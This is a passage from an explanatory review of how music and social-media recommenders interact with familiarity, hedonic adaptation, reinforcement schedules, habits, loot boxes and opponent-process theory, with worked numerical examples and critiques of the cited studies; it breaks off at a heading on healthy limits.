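Replacing 0.9 with 1 in this gives the original $0.05n^2$. With the pauses, liking peaks at 4.57 after ten earlier plays, compared with 3.8 after six without them. The track stays ahead of pop until $n=22$, and the net gain rises from 2.75 to about 19.8. The app can play pop during the pauses, so their only drawback is the delay. A myopic recommender returns to the jazz as soon as it beats pop, even if waiting longer would make the next play better.

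These numbers are optimistic, because familiarity in this example never fades or levels off. If she forgets the track between plays, as Ex2Vec assumes, long gaps early on would erase the familiarity built by earlier plays, so it would make sense to keep the first few plays fairly close together and spread out the later ones.

Advertisers have to fit their repetitions into a limited time. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, ask how many ads to show in a fixed period and when. In their model, an ad's benefit depends only on how many came before it, with diminishing returns. Each earlier ad also causes irritation, which shrinks by a factor $\delta$ per unit of time. (They call this operant conditioning, but it works like tedium.) For a given number of ads, the best schedule at times $t_0,\dots,t_n$ therefore minimizes

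$$\sum_{j<i}\delta^{\,t_i-t_j}.$$

Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal schedule for each possible number of ads, then picks the number with the highest total reward.

The best schedule is close to even spacing when irritation fades quickly, but when it fades slowly, the ads should bunch at the beginning and end of the period, with any others spaced evenly between. With four ads, for example, the formula gives a schedule with two at the start and two at the end whenever at least half of an ad's irritation would last the whole period. Bunching helps because an ad in the middle is fairly close to all the others, while one at the edge is far from those at the opposite end.

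That result depends on the period having a real end, because the model ignores irritation that carries over into the next session. A listener who hears two ads at the end of one session and two more at the start of the next would experience four in a row. The model also lets ads play at the same instant, which real ads can't do. In simulations of a video session with about 15 ads and a music session with about six, the computed schedules beat even spacing, random placement and showing half the ads at each end, though the differences looked small. Darmasubramanian and colleagues did not test real audiences, but they cite earlier field experiments in which the spacing of ads strongly affected memory and satiation.

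In the 2025 Deezer study, Sguerra and colleagues used their repetition curves to train a recommender, giving more weight to plays that the curves marked as reliable signs of interest. On past listening data, the share of held-out songs that appeared in users' top ten recommendations rose from 2.39% to 2.47%. This is a small improvement in choosing new songs for people, and it leaves open whether timing the repeats would keep them listening longer.

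## Hedonic adaptation, habituation and satiation

Psychologists have three terms for enjoyment that wears off: hedonic adaptation, habituation and satiation. The remedy may depend on which one is occurring. For example, a pause between plays of a song helps only if the listener's boredom fades during it.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated or constant stimulus, which recovers after a pause. Sunstein and Sharot (2024), in *The big idea*, give the example of a window table at a favourite restaurant. The pleasure fades over the first hour, but a short time in the noisy back room revives it. Satiation is a temporary drop in the desire for more of the same thing, as when someone too full to finish her main course still wants dessert. Hedonic adaptation is the return of felt enjoyment towards a baseline after circumstances change. A listener who buys better headphones may be delighted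 for a month, then enjoy music about as much as before.

The use of these terms varies. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, uses "satiation" for any drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, use their title term for getting used to bad circumstances as well as good ones.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The famous evidence for complete adaptation is a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman that compared lottery winners and paralysed accident victims with a control group. Many later writers say it found that winners were no happier than other people and accident victims no less happy. Curmei and colleagues, for instance, summarize its finding as a "negligible effect" of major life events.

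Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that the study reports neither result. The accident victims were less satisfied with life than the controls, by a statistically significant margin. The winners were more satisfied than the controls, though that difference could have been chance. The samples were so small that the study could easily have missed a real benefit from winning. It also compared different people at one point in time, so it couldn't show whether anyone's happiness changed and then recovered.

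Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, can show hedonic adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel in which people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7, and followed 61 people who became too disabled to work. Their average satisfaction fell from about 4.8 to 3.7 in the first year of disability, then rose to 4.1 two years later, recovering about a third of the loss. These averages are imprecise. Regressions that tracked changes within each person gave estimates of about 50% recovery for moderate disability and 30% for severe disability.

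The estimates depend heavily on the method. The recovery disappeared when the regressions also used differences between people. People who became disabled were already less satisfied than average beforehand, so comparing them with others could hide a recovery. The psychologist Richard Lucas found essentially no adaptation in the same surveys, and Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that his methods were closer to this kind of comparison. When Oswald and Powdthavee kept only people who had answered in every year, estimated adaptation to severe disability rose above 60%. Partial adaptation seems the best interpretation, but estimates of its extent vary widely.

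People adapt to some events more than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* reports that people get used to marriage within a couple of years. Other panel research, cited by Oswald and Powdthavee, finds that they do not seem to get used to unemployment. The benefits of lottery wins also last. Gardner and Oswald's *Money and Mental Wellbeing* found that people who won £1,000 to £120,000 had better psychological health two years later than people with small wins or none. Oswald and Winkelmann's *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* found that German winners became more satisfied with their lives, especially after big wins.

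### A minute of music and an episode of *Taxi*

Enjoyment of a song can fall within a minute. Curmei and colleagues report that in a 2008 study by Nelson and Meyvis, listeners' ratings of a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. In another experiment they review, ratings of paintings dropped by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students' ratings of a sticker they had chosen for themselves dropped by only 4.5 points in three days.

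Nelson and Meyvis also found that breaks made a massage and a looped fragment of a song more enjoyable. In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, with or without its adverts. The students then compared it with a similar programme, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 to +5, where positive numbers favoured *Taxi*. The average was 0.92 with adverts and −0.90 without. Another 74 students, who only read a description of the experiment, predicted the opposite, averaging −1.86 with adverts and 0.35 without.

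The researchers also tested whether the sitcom merely looked good next to dull adverts. They interrupted a four-minute cartoon with an advert that other students had liked at least as much as the cartoon, and the interruption still raised ratings from 4.47 to 5.38 on a seven-point scale. In further studies, interruptions did not help viewers who were slow to adapt, or improve videos that people don't tire of. A gripping serial may therefore gain nothing from a break. The researchers paid the students to take part, whereas a viewer at home can leave during the adverts.

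Breaks make unpleasant experiences worse, because they interrupt habituation. Sunstein and Sharot describe an experiment with an irritating noise. Of 119 people asked, 82 wanted a break from it, but those who got one suffered more overall.

### A baseline that stays put

Curmei and colleagues model hedonic adaptation as a drift of the preference vector towards a fixed baseline $\bar\pi$:

$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,(\bar\pi-\pi_t).$$

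Here $\gamma$ is the speed of return, and the update doesn't depend on the recommended item $v_t$. Suppose the listener's baseline is (0, 0.8) and some months of jazz have moved her tastes to (0.5, 0.8). With $\gamma$ at 0.1, her rating for pure jazz falls to 0.45 and then to about 0.41, whether the app plays jazz, pop or nothing. The myopic policy therefore also maximizes engagement, as it does with fixed tastes. If her ratings measure her enjoyment, this policy is also best for her.

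The baseline matters more in combination with other effects. Curmei and colleagues combined mere exposure with drift toward the baseline, which they gave a strength of 0.01. If exposure has a strength of 0.1, playing the same jazz track forever moves the listener's taste 10/11 of the way from her baseline to that track. If the two strengths were equal, her taste would stop halfway. After the jazz stopped, the 0.01 drift would erase half of the acquired taste in about 69 steps, so the app would have to keep playing jazz to preserve it.

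This model fits the interruption experiments badly. It treats enjoyment as depending only on time, so a viewer whose enjoyment is already falling should enjoy the sitcom less after an advert break. The model also has tastes returning to a baseline, but the panel studies measured satisfaction, not tastes. For example, a lottery winner whose mood returns to normal may still prefer the new house to the old flat.

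### A baseline that catches up

The alternative is to leave tastes alone and let the standard of comparison move. Write $q_t$ for the quality of a recommendation, $b_t$ for the baseline and $e_t$ for felt enjoyment:

$$e_t=q_t-b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+\rho\,(q_t-b_t).$$

The catch-up rate $\rho$ is the share of the gap that closes at each step. Curmei and colleagues include a similar moving baseline in their model of operant conditioning, but note that it is closer to the literature on adaptation. As an example, suppose the baseline starts at 5, the catch-up rate is 0.2, and the app raises quality to 7.

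| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt gain if quality stays at 7 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Quality needed to keep the gain at 2 | 7 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

To keep the gain at 2, the app must raise quality by 0.4 at every step. If the best track in the catalogue is a 10, the app can do this for only eight tracks.

Each step raises the baseline by $\rho e_t$, so the enjoyment from $T$ recommendations adds up to

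$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e_t=\frac{b_T-b_0}{\rho}.$$

Only the first and last baselines matter for total enjoyment, so an improvement from 5 to 7 is worth at most 10 units, however long it lasts.

If engagement equals enjoyment, the app should always play the best track available, because better quality at any step raises the final baseline. If great tracks are scarce, it should save them for the end, so that they don't make later tracks less enjoyable. In a five-track session, replacing a 7 with a 10 adds 3 units to total enjoyment in the last slot but only 1.23 in the first. This assumes that the listener stays to the end and that the next session doesn't count.

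Maximizing listening time gives a different answer. Suppose the listener leaves as soon as her felt enjoyment drops below 1. An app that plays only tracks of quality 10 gives her enjoyment of 5, then 4, then 3.2, and loses her after eight tracks. An app that starts at quality 6 and raises it by 0.2 per track keeps her for 21. No policy can keep her longer, because every track she is willing to hear raises her baseline by at least 0.2.

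Her total enjoyment is 20.8 units with the first app and 21 with the second. The second app gets thirteen more plays by holding back its best music, but she gets almost no extra enjoyment for the extra time. With either app, her baseline ends above 9, so ordinary music disappoints her.

The app has this incentive to hold back only if adaptation is nearly complete. Suppose only a share $k$ of the rise in her baseline counts against her enjoyment. If the app plays only 10s, her enjoyment never falls below $5(1-k)$. When $k$ is 0.8 or lower, that is at least 1, so she never leaves. The app then has no reason to hold back, and the policy that keeps her listening longest is also the one she enjoys most.

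The main disability estimates, 30% to 50%, would be well below that threshold, but adaptation to disability is a poor guide to how people adapt to playlists. People also differ in how quickly their enjoyment declines. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes three groups, whose enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily or drops quickly at the start. Rationing might hold the attention of people in the last group but make the app worse for those in the first.

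### Variety and pauses

A single baseline for everything can't explain the cartoon experiment, because the advert was as likeable as the cartoon. A dull advert would have made the cartoon look better by lowering the viewers' standard. The viewers seem to have tired of the cartoon in particular. Redden reviews food experiments with the same pattern. Liking falls most for the food people have just eaten, and it falls more for foods that share its flavour or texture than for other foods.

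We can model this by giving each genre its own baseline. When the app plays a genre of quality 7, that genre's baseline moves a fifth of the way towards 7, and otherwise it moves a fifth of the way back to 5. Variety then increases enjoyment without any improvement in quality. Enjoyment falls to zero if the app plays one genre continuously, but settles at about 1.11 per track if it alternates between two and 1.48 if it rotates among three.

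An app with only one genre can insert silence between tracks instead. If it plays a track at every other step, enjoyment of each track again settles at 1.11. From the thirteenth step on, total enjoyment is higher than with continuous play. A myopic app never pauses, because even a faintly enjoyed track gives more immediate enjoyment than silence. But a pause can raise total enjoyment even in a session of ten steps. Playing four tracks, pausing for one step and then playing five more gives about 9.45 units of enjoyment, compared with 8.93 for ten tracks in a row.

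How long a break must last to restore enjoyment is uncertain. Redden cites a study in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. In another, people heard the chorus of their favourite song twenty times, and their enjoyment seemed to have recovered little even three weeks later. A listener who has played a song far too often may need months away from it.

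Variety and pauses can benefit both the company and the listener because they make each track more enjoyable. The benefit to the listener is less clear when variety also makes her consume more. In one experiment that Redden describes, varying the food across a four-course meal increased intake by over 40%. A more varied feed could likewise keep someone up later than she intended.

An app can also make the same content feel more varied. People in one of Redden's experiments tired of jellybeans more slowly when the labels named the flavours, although everyone ate the same assortment. *Low detail future variety* reports that telling listeners roughly what genre is coming, but not the artist or song, can provide relief during repetitive listening. Kim (2023) argues that firms can slow the decline in enjoyment by changing how they structure what people consume.

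Users may not choose the breaks that would help them. People in the experiments Redden reviews consumed too fast and chose not to take breaks. Nelson and colleagues suggest one reason is that a sitcom is more fun than an advert at any given moment, even if the advert would make the rest of the sitcom better. If a recommender learns from skips, it will learn to remove the breaks.

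## Reward schedules, surprise and habit

Familiarity and boredom depend on what the listener hears, while in operant conditioning her actions become more or less frequent according to what follows them. If she opens the app on the bus and finds a song she loves, she is more likely to open it on the next ride.

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes an action more frequent, and punishment is any that makes it less frequent. Removing something unpleasant also reinforces an action, as when skipping a track ends an irritating noise. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, although Curmei and colleagues use the term for avoiding actions with bad consequences, which is closer to punishment. Extinction occurs when an action becomes less frequent because its reward has stopped.

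### Four schedules

A reinforcement schedule determines which responses earn a reward. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of responses. On an interval schedule, it becomes available after some time, and the next response earns it. The number or the time can be fixed or variable. Ferster and Skinner catalogued the resulting behaviour in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), mostly with pigeons pecking a disc for grain.

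| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical pattern | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth response, say | A pause after each reward, then a fast run | A café card with every tenth coffee free |
| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of responses, ten on average | Fast and steady, with little pausing | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A pause, then faster and faster as the time comes round | A daily login bonus |
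| Variable interval | The first response after an unpredictable time | Steady but slower | Checking for a message |

On a variable-ratio schedule, the response just after a reward is as likely to be rewarded as any other, so pausing has no advantage. On a variable-interval schedule, responding very fast brings few extra rewards, because elapsed time limits how many are available. People in laboratories don't always behave like pigeons. On fixed intervals, for example, some count the seconds.

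Animals that were rewarded only some of the time usually keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than animals that were rewarded every time. One explanation is that they have trouble noticing the change. If every lever press used to be rewarded, a single unrewarded press breaks the pattern, but if each press was rewarded with probability one quarter, ten unrewarded presses in a row would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Another explanation is that intermittent reward trains animals to persist, because they have often succeeded after several failures. On either explanation, a listener used to one good suggestion in four should take longer to give up on an app whose suggestions have turned bad than a listener used to good suggestions every time.

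### Prediction errors

The standard model of learning from rewards keeps a running estimate $V$ of how much reward to expect and corrects it after each outcome $r$:

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V).$$

The difference $r-V$ is the prediction error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, a reward is worth 1 and the estimate starts at 0. If the reward comes every time, the errors are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and after twenty rewards the error is only 0.12. If the reward comes a quarter of the time, the estimate eventually fluctuates around 0.25, so each reward still produces an error of about +0.75, however long the schedule runs.

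When a reward is given a quarter of the time, each miss produces an error of about −0.25, which popular accounts of slot machines often leave out. Misses are three times as common as wins, so the errors average zero. The rule uses the same equation as the baseline that catches up with enjoyment, so the errors add up to the total change in the estimate divided by $\alpha$. A sure reward therefore produces 10 units of surprise in the long run, and a reward given a quarter of the time produces 2.5 on average.

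An unpredictable reward keeps people scrolling more than a sure one only if disappointments matter less to them than pleasant surprises. Suppose that disappointments count half as much and that people scroll in proportion to the surprise they feel. Once people have learned how often to expect the reward, a reward given with probability $p$ yields an average of $0.5\,p(1-p)$ per step, which is highest when $p$ is one half. By about the fiftieth step, a reward given half the time has produced more total scrolling than a sure one. A myopic app would therefore give the reward every time, while a far-sighted app would withhold it half the time. But if disappointments matter more than equal pleasures, as economists generally find with money, withholding the reward at random reduces scrolling, and the far-sighted app has no reason to do it.

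The rule also predicts extinction incorrectly. When rewards stop, the estimate shrinks by a tenth with each response, whatever the earlier schedule was. For the animal that was always rewarded, the estimate starts at 1 and takes thirteen unrewarded responses to fall to about 0.25, where the other animal's estimate starts. The equation therefore predicts that constant reward produces more persistent behaviour, which is the reverse of the usual finding. A better model would let the animal also judge whether the schedule has changed.

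### Tastes that follow surprise

In Curmei and colleagues' model of operant conditioning, surprise changes what the user likes as well as what she expects. Write $r_t$ for the rating of the current item and $\bar r_t$ for an average of past ratings in which older ones count for less. Then

$$s_t=\arctan(r_t-\bar r_t),\qquad \pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t-\pi_t\big).$$

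The arctangent limits the effect of very large surprises, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ is $+1$ for a good surprise and $-1$ for a bad one. The preference vector therefore moves towards the item after a good surprise and towards the item's exact opposite after a bad one.

The listener starts at (0, 0.8) again, with $\gamma$ at 0.1, and hears the pure jazz track, which she rates 0. If her recent average is 0.8, the track disappoints her and she moves to about (−0.07, 0.75), now slightly averse to jazz. If the app has been playing tracks she dislikes and her average is −0.5, the same track is a relief and she moves to about (0.05, 0.76).

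The manuscript prints the subtraction in reverse, as past average minus current rating, and Curmei's dissertation, *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* (2024), repeats it. Taken literally, the formula would make people dislike whatever pleasantly surprised them. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so this is almost certainly a mistake. Both versions also give the range of the arctangent as −1 to 1, when it is about −1.57 to 1.57. The wrong range is harmless at the strength used in the simulations, 0.1.

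In simulation, the rule makes the user's preferences repeatedly strengthen and collapse. A greedy recommender starts with an item she likes, which surprises her because she expects nothing yet. Her taste moves towards the item, its predicted rating rises, and the recommender picks it again. Eventually her expectations catch up with her ratings. A little random noise then makes one rating fall below what she expected, and her taste for the item drops, but the recommender keeps showing it because it is still the best match. Her expectations fall more slowly than her ratings, so each showing disappoints her more, until she has almost no preferences left. Once her expectations have faded too, another item happens to please her and the cycle restarts.

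The collapse happens so easily because bad surprises lower a strong taste much more than good ones raise it. If the listener's taste for pure pop is 0.8, a rating 0.1 above expectation raises it by 0.002, while a rating 0.1 below lowers it by 0.018. Softmax recommenders produced milder swings, which grew larger and faster as the recommenders favoured high ratings more strongly. Adding a mere-exposure effect of equal strength largely hid the cycles, but they returned when the researchers halved it.

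Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles. They suggest that psychologists may never have studied this kind of repeated stimulus, or that the model may be wrong, and they propose weakening the response to bad surprises.

Under this rule, a far-sighted app that maximizes engagement could occasionally play a song the listener will hate, provided she doesn't leave. Suppose her taste for pop and her expectations have both settled at 0.8, and each new rating makes up half of the running average that sets her expectations. The app plays her one track at (0, −1), the opposite of pop, which she rates −0.8. The bad surprise pushes her away from that track and so towards pop, and the next few pop tracks surprise her pleasantly because her expectations have dropped. Without noise, her taste for pop settles at about 0.85, and the extra enjoyment makes up for the bad track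 after about 36 plays. No experiment described here supports this prediction, which is another reason to doubt the rule.

### Posting for likes

The best evidence for reward learning on real platforms concerns what people post. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. They treated each post like an animal's lever press in a conditioning experiment, and the likes it received as the reward.

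In the model, posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. The more likes someone has come to expect, the more she expects to lose by waiting, so she should post sooner. After each post, a prediction error updates both her expected rate of likes and how long she waits before posting again.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained posting times better than a fixed personal posting habit did. The gap between a user's posts was about 18% shorter, or around eight hours, when their estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gap was 8% to 18% shorter. The model also suggested that each like was worth less to people with many followers, who may have become used to getting likes.

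People may post more in weeks when they have something worth showing, and those posts may also attract more likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran a 25-minute experiment in which 176 people could post memes as often as they wished. The supposed audience gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013), which is fairly good evidence that likes affect how often people post, at least within a short session.

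The experiment varied the number of likes but kept their unpredictability about the same in both conditions, so it can't show whether random rewards keep people engaged better than steady ones. The platform data don't show that the rewards follow a variable-ratio schedule either, because the model's central prediction holds on both ratio and interval schedules.

### Habits

A habit is a response that a familiar context triggers and that persists when its outcome loses value, whereas a preference should change with the outcome's value. Experimenters test whether a rat presses a lever for food out of habit by making the food worthless to the rat, for instance by letting it eat its fill beforehand, and checking whether it still presses.

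In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, the psychologist Wendy Wood and colleagues did something similar with people, giving cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they didn't like the stale popcorn. They ate less of it in a meeting room, and so did people in a cinema who had to use their non-dominant hand. In earlier diary studies by Wood, Quinn and Kashy, people were often thinking about something else while doing things they did almost daily in the same setting.

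A recommender trained on the amount eaten would infer that these people enjoy stale popcorn. The same problem arises with the listener who plays jazz every evening without caring for it, because you can't tell from her listening history alone whether she has a taste or a habit. A change of context might help distinguish the two. If she stops playing jazz when she moves house, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

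Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulate a user who is partly habitual and partly planning. The value of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is a weighted average,

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\,Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a)+(1-\beta)\,Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a).$$

The planning part works out consequences from a mental model of the world. The habitual part learns from prediction errors after outcomes occur, so it is slow to adjust when an outcome changes.

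Suppose opening the app at bedtime used to be worth 1 to the listener but is now worth −0.5, and she opens it whenever the combined value from habit and planning is above zero. If she knows of the change and acts only on planning, she stops at once. With the two systems weighted equally and a learning rate of 0.1, she opens it four more times, or nine if habit has four fifths of the weight. A company that made its app worse and measured use for a week could therefore see almost no loss and keep the change.

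In the full simulation, the user moves among healthy, neutral and social-media states and sometimes suffers aftereffects from heavy use. The recommender is a bandit that learns which of four kinds of content the user accepts most readily, giving more weight to recent responses. More simulated users found the best long-term behaviour when planning had more weight. When the researchers hid the healthy state from the users' planning, many more failed to find it, even with planning and habit weighted equally.

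Bolis and colleagues call any user who isn't following the optimal policy "addicted". This includes users who are still learning or are mistaken, so the paper's counts of "addicted" users are weak evidence about compulsion.

A follow-up by Livella, Bolis and colleagues, *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (2026), separates users who choose short-term rewards too often from those who are healthy, balanced or undecided. When the recommender only maximized engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly fell into overuse, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Adding a second module that earned rewards when users stayed away reduced overuse, but many users eventually quit. Training both modules on every interaction kept more users in moderate use.

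In the simulations, a company can restrain overuse and keep its audience. The researchers wrote the harms into the simulations, including a 50% chance in one example that a short visit turns into a long one. Nobody has yet estimated those numbers from actual users, so the result may not carry over to real people.

### Feeds and slot machines

Writers often compare a social media feed to a slot machine, and the comparison is partly right. A feed resembles a variable-ratio schedule in that each swipe brings a new item, the user can't tell whether it will be good, and swiping more brings more good items.

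Checking for messages fits it less well. Messages arrive whether or not anyone looks, so checking is closer to a variable-interval schedule. If about one message arrives per hour, someone who checks every minute receives no more than someone who checks every ten minutes. The pigeons' steady but slower pecking would be the better comparison. Opening an app to see what is new resembles both schedules, since new posts build up with time and scrolling then uncovers them one by one.

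What sets the odds of a reward matters more. The maker of a slot machine chooses how often it pays out, and needs players to lose money on average. In a feed, the recommender affects the odds by choosing what to show, and a myopic recommender is designed to make every item a hit. Its misses come from poor predictions, a shortage of good content and the adverts the company inserts. Better predictions would bring such a feed closer to continuous reward and make it less like a slot machine. The odds of getting likes depend on other users and on how many of them the platform shows the post to.

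A recommender trained to maximize long-term use could learn to hold back good items if doing so increased later use, even if no designer chose a gambling schedule. To demonstrate this, researchers would need to show that a feed holds back items it predicts the user would enjoy, and that the gaps keep people scrolling. The studies by Lindström and colleagues and Bolis and colleagues test neither point. The slot-machine claim is a reasonable hypothesis about the rhythm of a feed's rewards, but it remains unproven that feeds are designed to produce that rhythm.

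### Loot boxes

The comparison is much closer for loot boxes, which are virtual crates with random contents in video games. Players earn them through play or buy them with real money. Most contain common items, and a few contain a rare costume or weapon. Games often add flashing lights, celebratory sounds and animations in which a rare item almost appears (Petrova, 2026, *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling*).

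With loot boxes, the publisher does set the odds. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants. Players who keep buying until they get it spend $200 on average. Half have it by the 69th box, but 37% still lack it after 100 boxes and 13% after 200. The chance stays the same after each failure, as on a variable-ratio schedule, though some games guarantee the item after a set number of tries. Unlike a slot machine, a loot box always gives the player something, which is one reason its legal status is disputed.

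People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), a systematic review, found a positive relationship in 12 of 13 publications, with an average correlation of 0.27. *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*, by Garea, Drummond and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.26. A correlation of that size accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) found the link among 1,172 gamers who did not know what the survey was about, so it doesn't depend on worried players volunteering for loot-box studies.

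Researchers dispute why buying loot boxes and problem gambling are linked. Loot boxes may lead people to gamble, people with gambling problems may be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsivity may produce both. The surveys can't show which explanation is right. In a Canadian survey that Petrova reports, over half of the gamblers who bought loot boxes had moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with about a fifth of those who played games but bought none. All 3,709 participants already gambled at least monthly, so the survey can't show how they started gambling.

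Problem gamblers spent less in the game *Heroes of the Storm* after its publisher removed loot boxes, according to *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*. This is some evidence that loot boxes attract people with gambling problems, because removing them should have mattered less if these players overspent on everything in games. However, the drop was no longer statistically significant in one analysis that corrected for multiple tests.

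Studies that follow people over time test whether loot-box spending precedes gambling. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, tried to repeat an earlier finding that young adults who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to be gambling six months later. They surveyed 54 non-gamblers again after six months, and only seven had started gambling. Each doubling of loot-box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). A Bayesian analysis favoured the link, but it used the earlier study's results as its starting point, so it was not independent confirmation. Some of the seven may have been returning to gambling, because 35 of the 83 people who entered the study as non-gamblers had gambled before.

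Loot-box spending predicted how much money people later gambled, but spending on items with known contents did not once the researchers accounted for loot boxes. This makes a general willingness to spend a less likely explanation, though a taste for risk would produce the same pattern.

The evidence that gaming leads to gambling is more consistent for adolescents than for adults. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a 2025 review, found that all five studies following adolescents linked early exposure to microtransactions or gambling advertising with later gambling problems. Two of the four relevant studies of adults found a link. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025) reports on a further study, which followed more than 500 Belgian adolescents for a year and found that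 they played gambling-like games before they gambled for money.

Loot box purchases would tend to come before gambling even if they had no effect on it, because a teenager who likes taking risks can buy a loot box years before a casino will admit him. An experiment could randomly offer some players loot boxes and others the same items at fixed prices, then compare how many in each group go on to gamble.

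## Opponent processes and relief from withdrawal

Negative reinforcement also works on moods. A listener who feels restless without her music app can end the restlessness by opening it, which makes her more likely to open it the next time she feels that way. According to opponent-process theory, her earlier use of the app may have caused the restlessness.

### A fast reaction and a slow one

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed that the nervous system counteracts strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant. A pleasant event triggers a reaction, $a$, that starts quickly and stops when the event stops. That reaction triggers an opposite one, $b$, that builds and fades slowly. The person feels the difference, $a-b$. Pleasure therefore peaks early, before $b$ has built up, and then settles at a lower level. When the event ends, only $b$ remains, so the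 person feels worse than before the event until $b$ fades.

Repetition makes $b$ start sooner, grow larger and last longer, while $a$ hardly changes, so the pleasure shrinks and the slump afterwards deepens. $b$ weakens again with disuse. Solomon's *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980) lists a contrasting feeling afterwards, tolerance and withdrawal as signs of the process.

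The most precise evidence in the 1974 paper comes from dogs that received electric shocks. Their first reaction is unpleasant and the after-reaction is relief. During the first few shocks, some dogs' heart rates rose by 150 beats a minute, then fell to 20 or 30 below normal and recovered within a minute. After several sessions, the shocks barely raised the heart rate, but afterwards it sometimes dropped more than 50 beats below normal and took two to five minutes to recover. If the drop were only a contrast with the state before it, a weaker first reaction should have produced a smaller drop. The evidence about people is less precise, because Solomon and Corbit describe opiate use, love and parachute jumping mostly with words for feelings, such as "euphoria" and "loneliness", rather than with measurements.

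They also explain why most pleasures don't become addictive. A lasting cycle requires a long and very unpleasant after-reaction that another dose removes at once, and the person must have learned to use another dose to remove it. A dog given a single M&M became tense and stared at the experimenter's hand, but it lost interest within about 30 seconds without needing another. Whether an app can produce such a cycle therefore depends partly on how long the slump lasts after someone closes it.

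### A worked example

Suppose the listener's after-reaction $b$ starts at zero. At each step she either uses the app or abstains:

$$b_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0.9\,b_t+0.8 & \text{if she uses it}\\ 0.9\,b_t & \text{if she abstains}\end{cases}\qquad \text{mood}_t=\begin{cases}5-0.8\,b_t & \text{if she uses it}\\ -b_t & \text{if she abstains.}\end{cases}$$

Using the app gives her 5 units of pleasure and masks a fifth of the after-reaction. If she uses it at every step, her choices change as follows.

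| Earlier uses in a row | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-reaction $b$ | 0 | 3.28 | 5.21 | 7.03 | 8 |
| Mood if she uses the app | 5 | 2.38 | 0.83 | −0.62 | −1.4 |
| Mood if she abstains | 0 | −3.28 | −5.21 | −7.03 | −8 |
| Advantage of using | 5 | 5.66 | 6.04 | 6.41 | 6.6 |

By the sixteenth session, she feels worse while using the app than she did before she tried it. But abstaining now feels even worse, so the advantage of using the app has grown from 5 to 6.6.

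If she quits after long use, her mood drops to −8 and then recovers by a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. For 17 steps she feels worse than if she had kept using the app, and by then she is about 43 units behind. She makes up the loss about 57 steps after quitting. If her own discount factor is below about 0.98, quitting for good isn't worth it to her, even though she would eventually feel better.

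A company that measures engagement sees only the advantage. At first, a friend's invitation worth 6 units would have drawn her away from the app, but from the eleventh session it would not. She would also want about a third more money to skip a session than she would have at the start. By both measures, the app seems to have become more valuable to her, but her mood during use has fallen from 5 to −1.4.

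The advantage grows only because of the masking. If mood during use were $5-b$, the advantage would stay at 5 while her mood fell to −3. The company would see steady engagement, which would still hide the decline.

George Koob and Michel Le Moal extended the theory in 2001. According to Gradu and Recht's *Online Control For Adaptive Tapering Of Medications* (2023), the extended theory holds that repeated drug use can keep the body's regulatory system away from its normal baseline, a condition called allostasis. In the example, suppose the listener's resting mood sinks by 2 units. She now feels −3.4 when using the app and −10 when she first abstains. After quitting, she recovers only to −2 until her resting mood recovers. Using the app still feels 6.6 units better than first abstaining, so engagement wouldn't reveal this change.

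### Healthy limits

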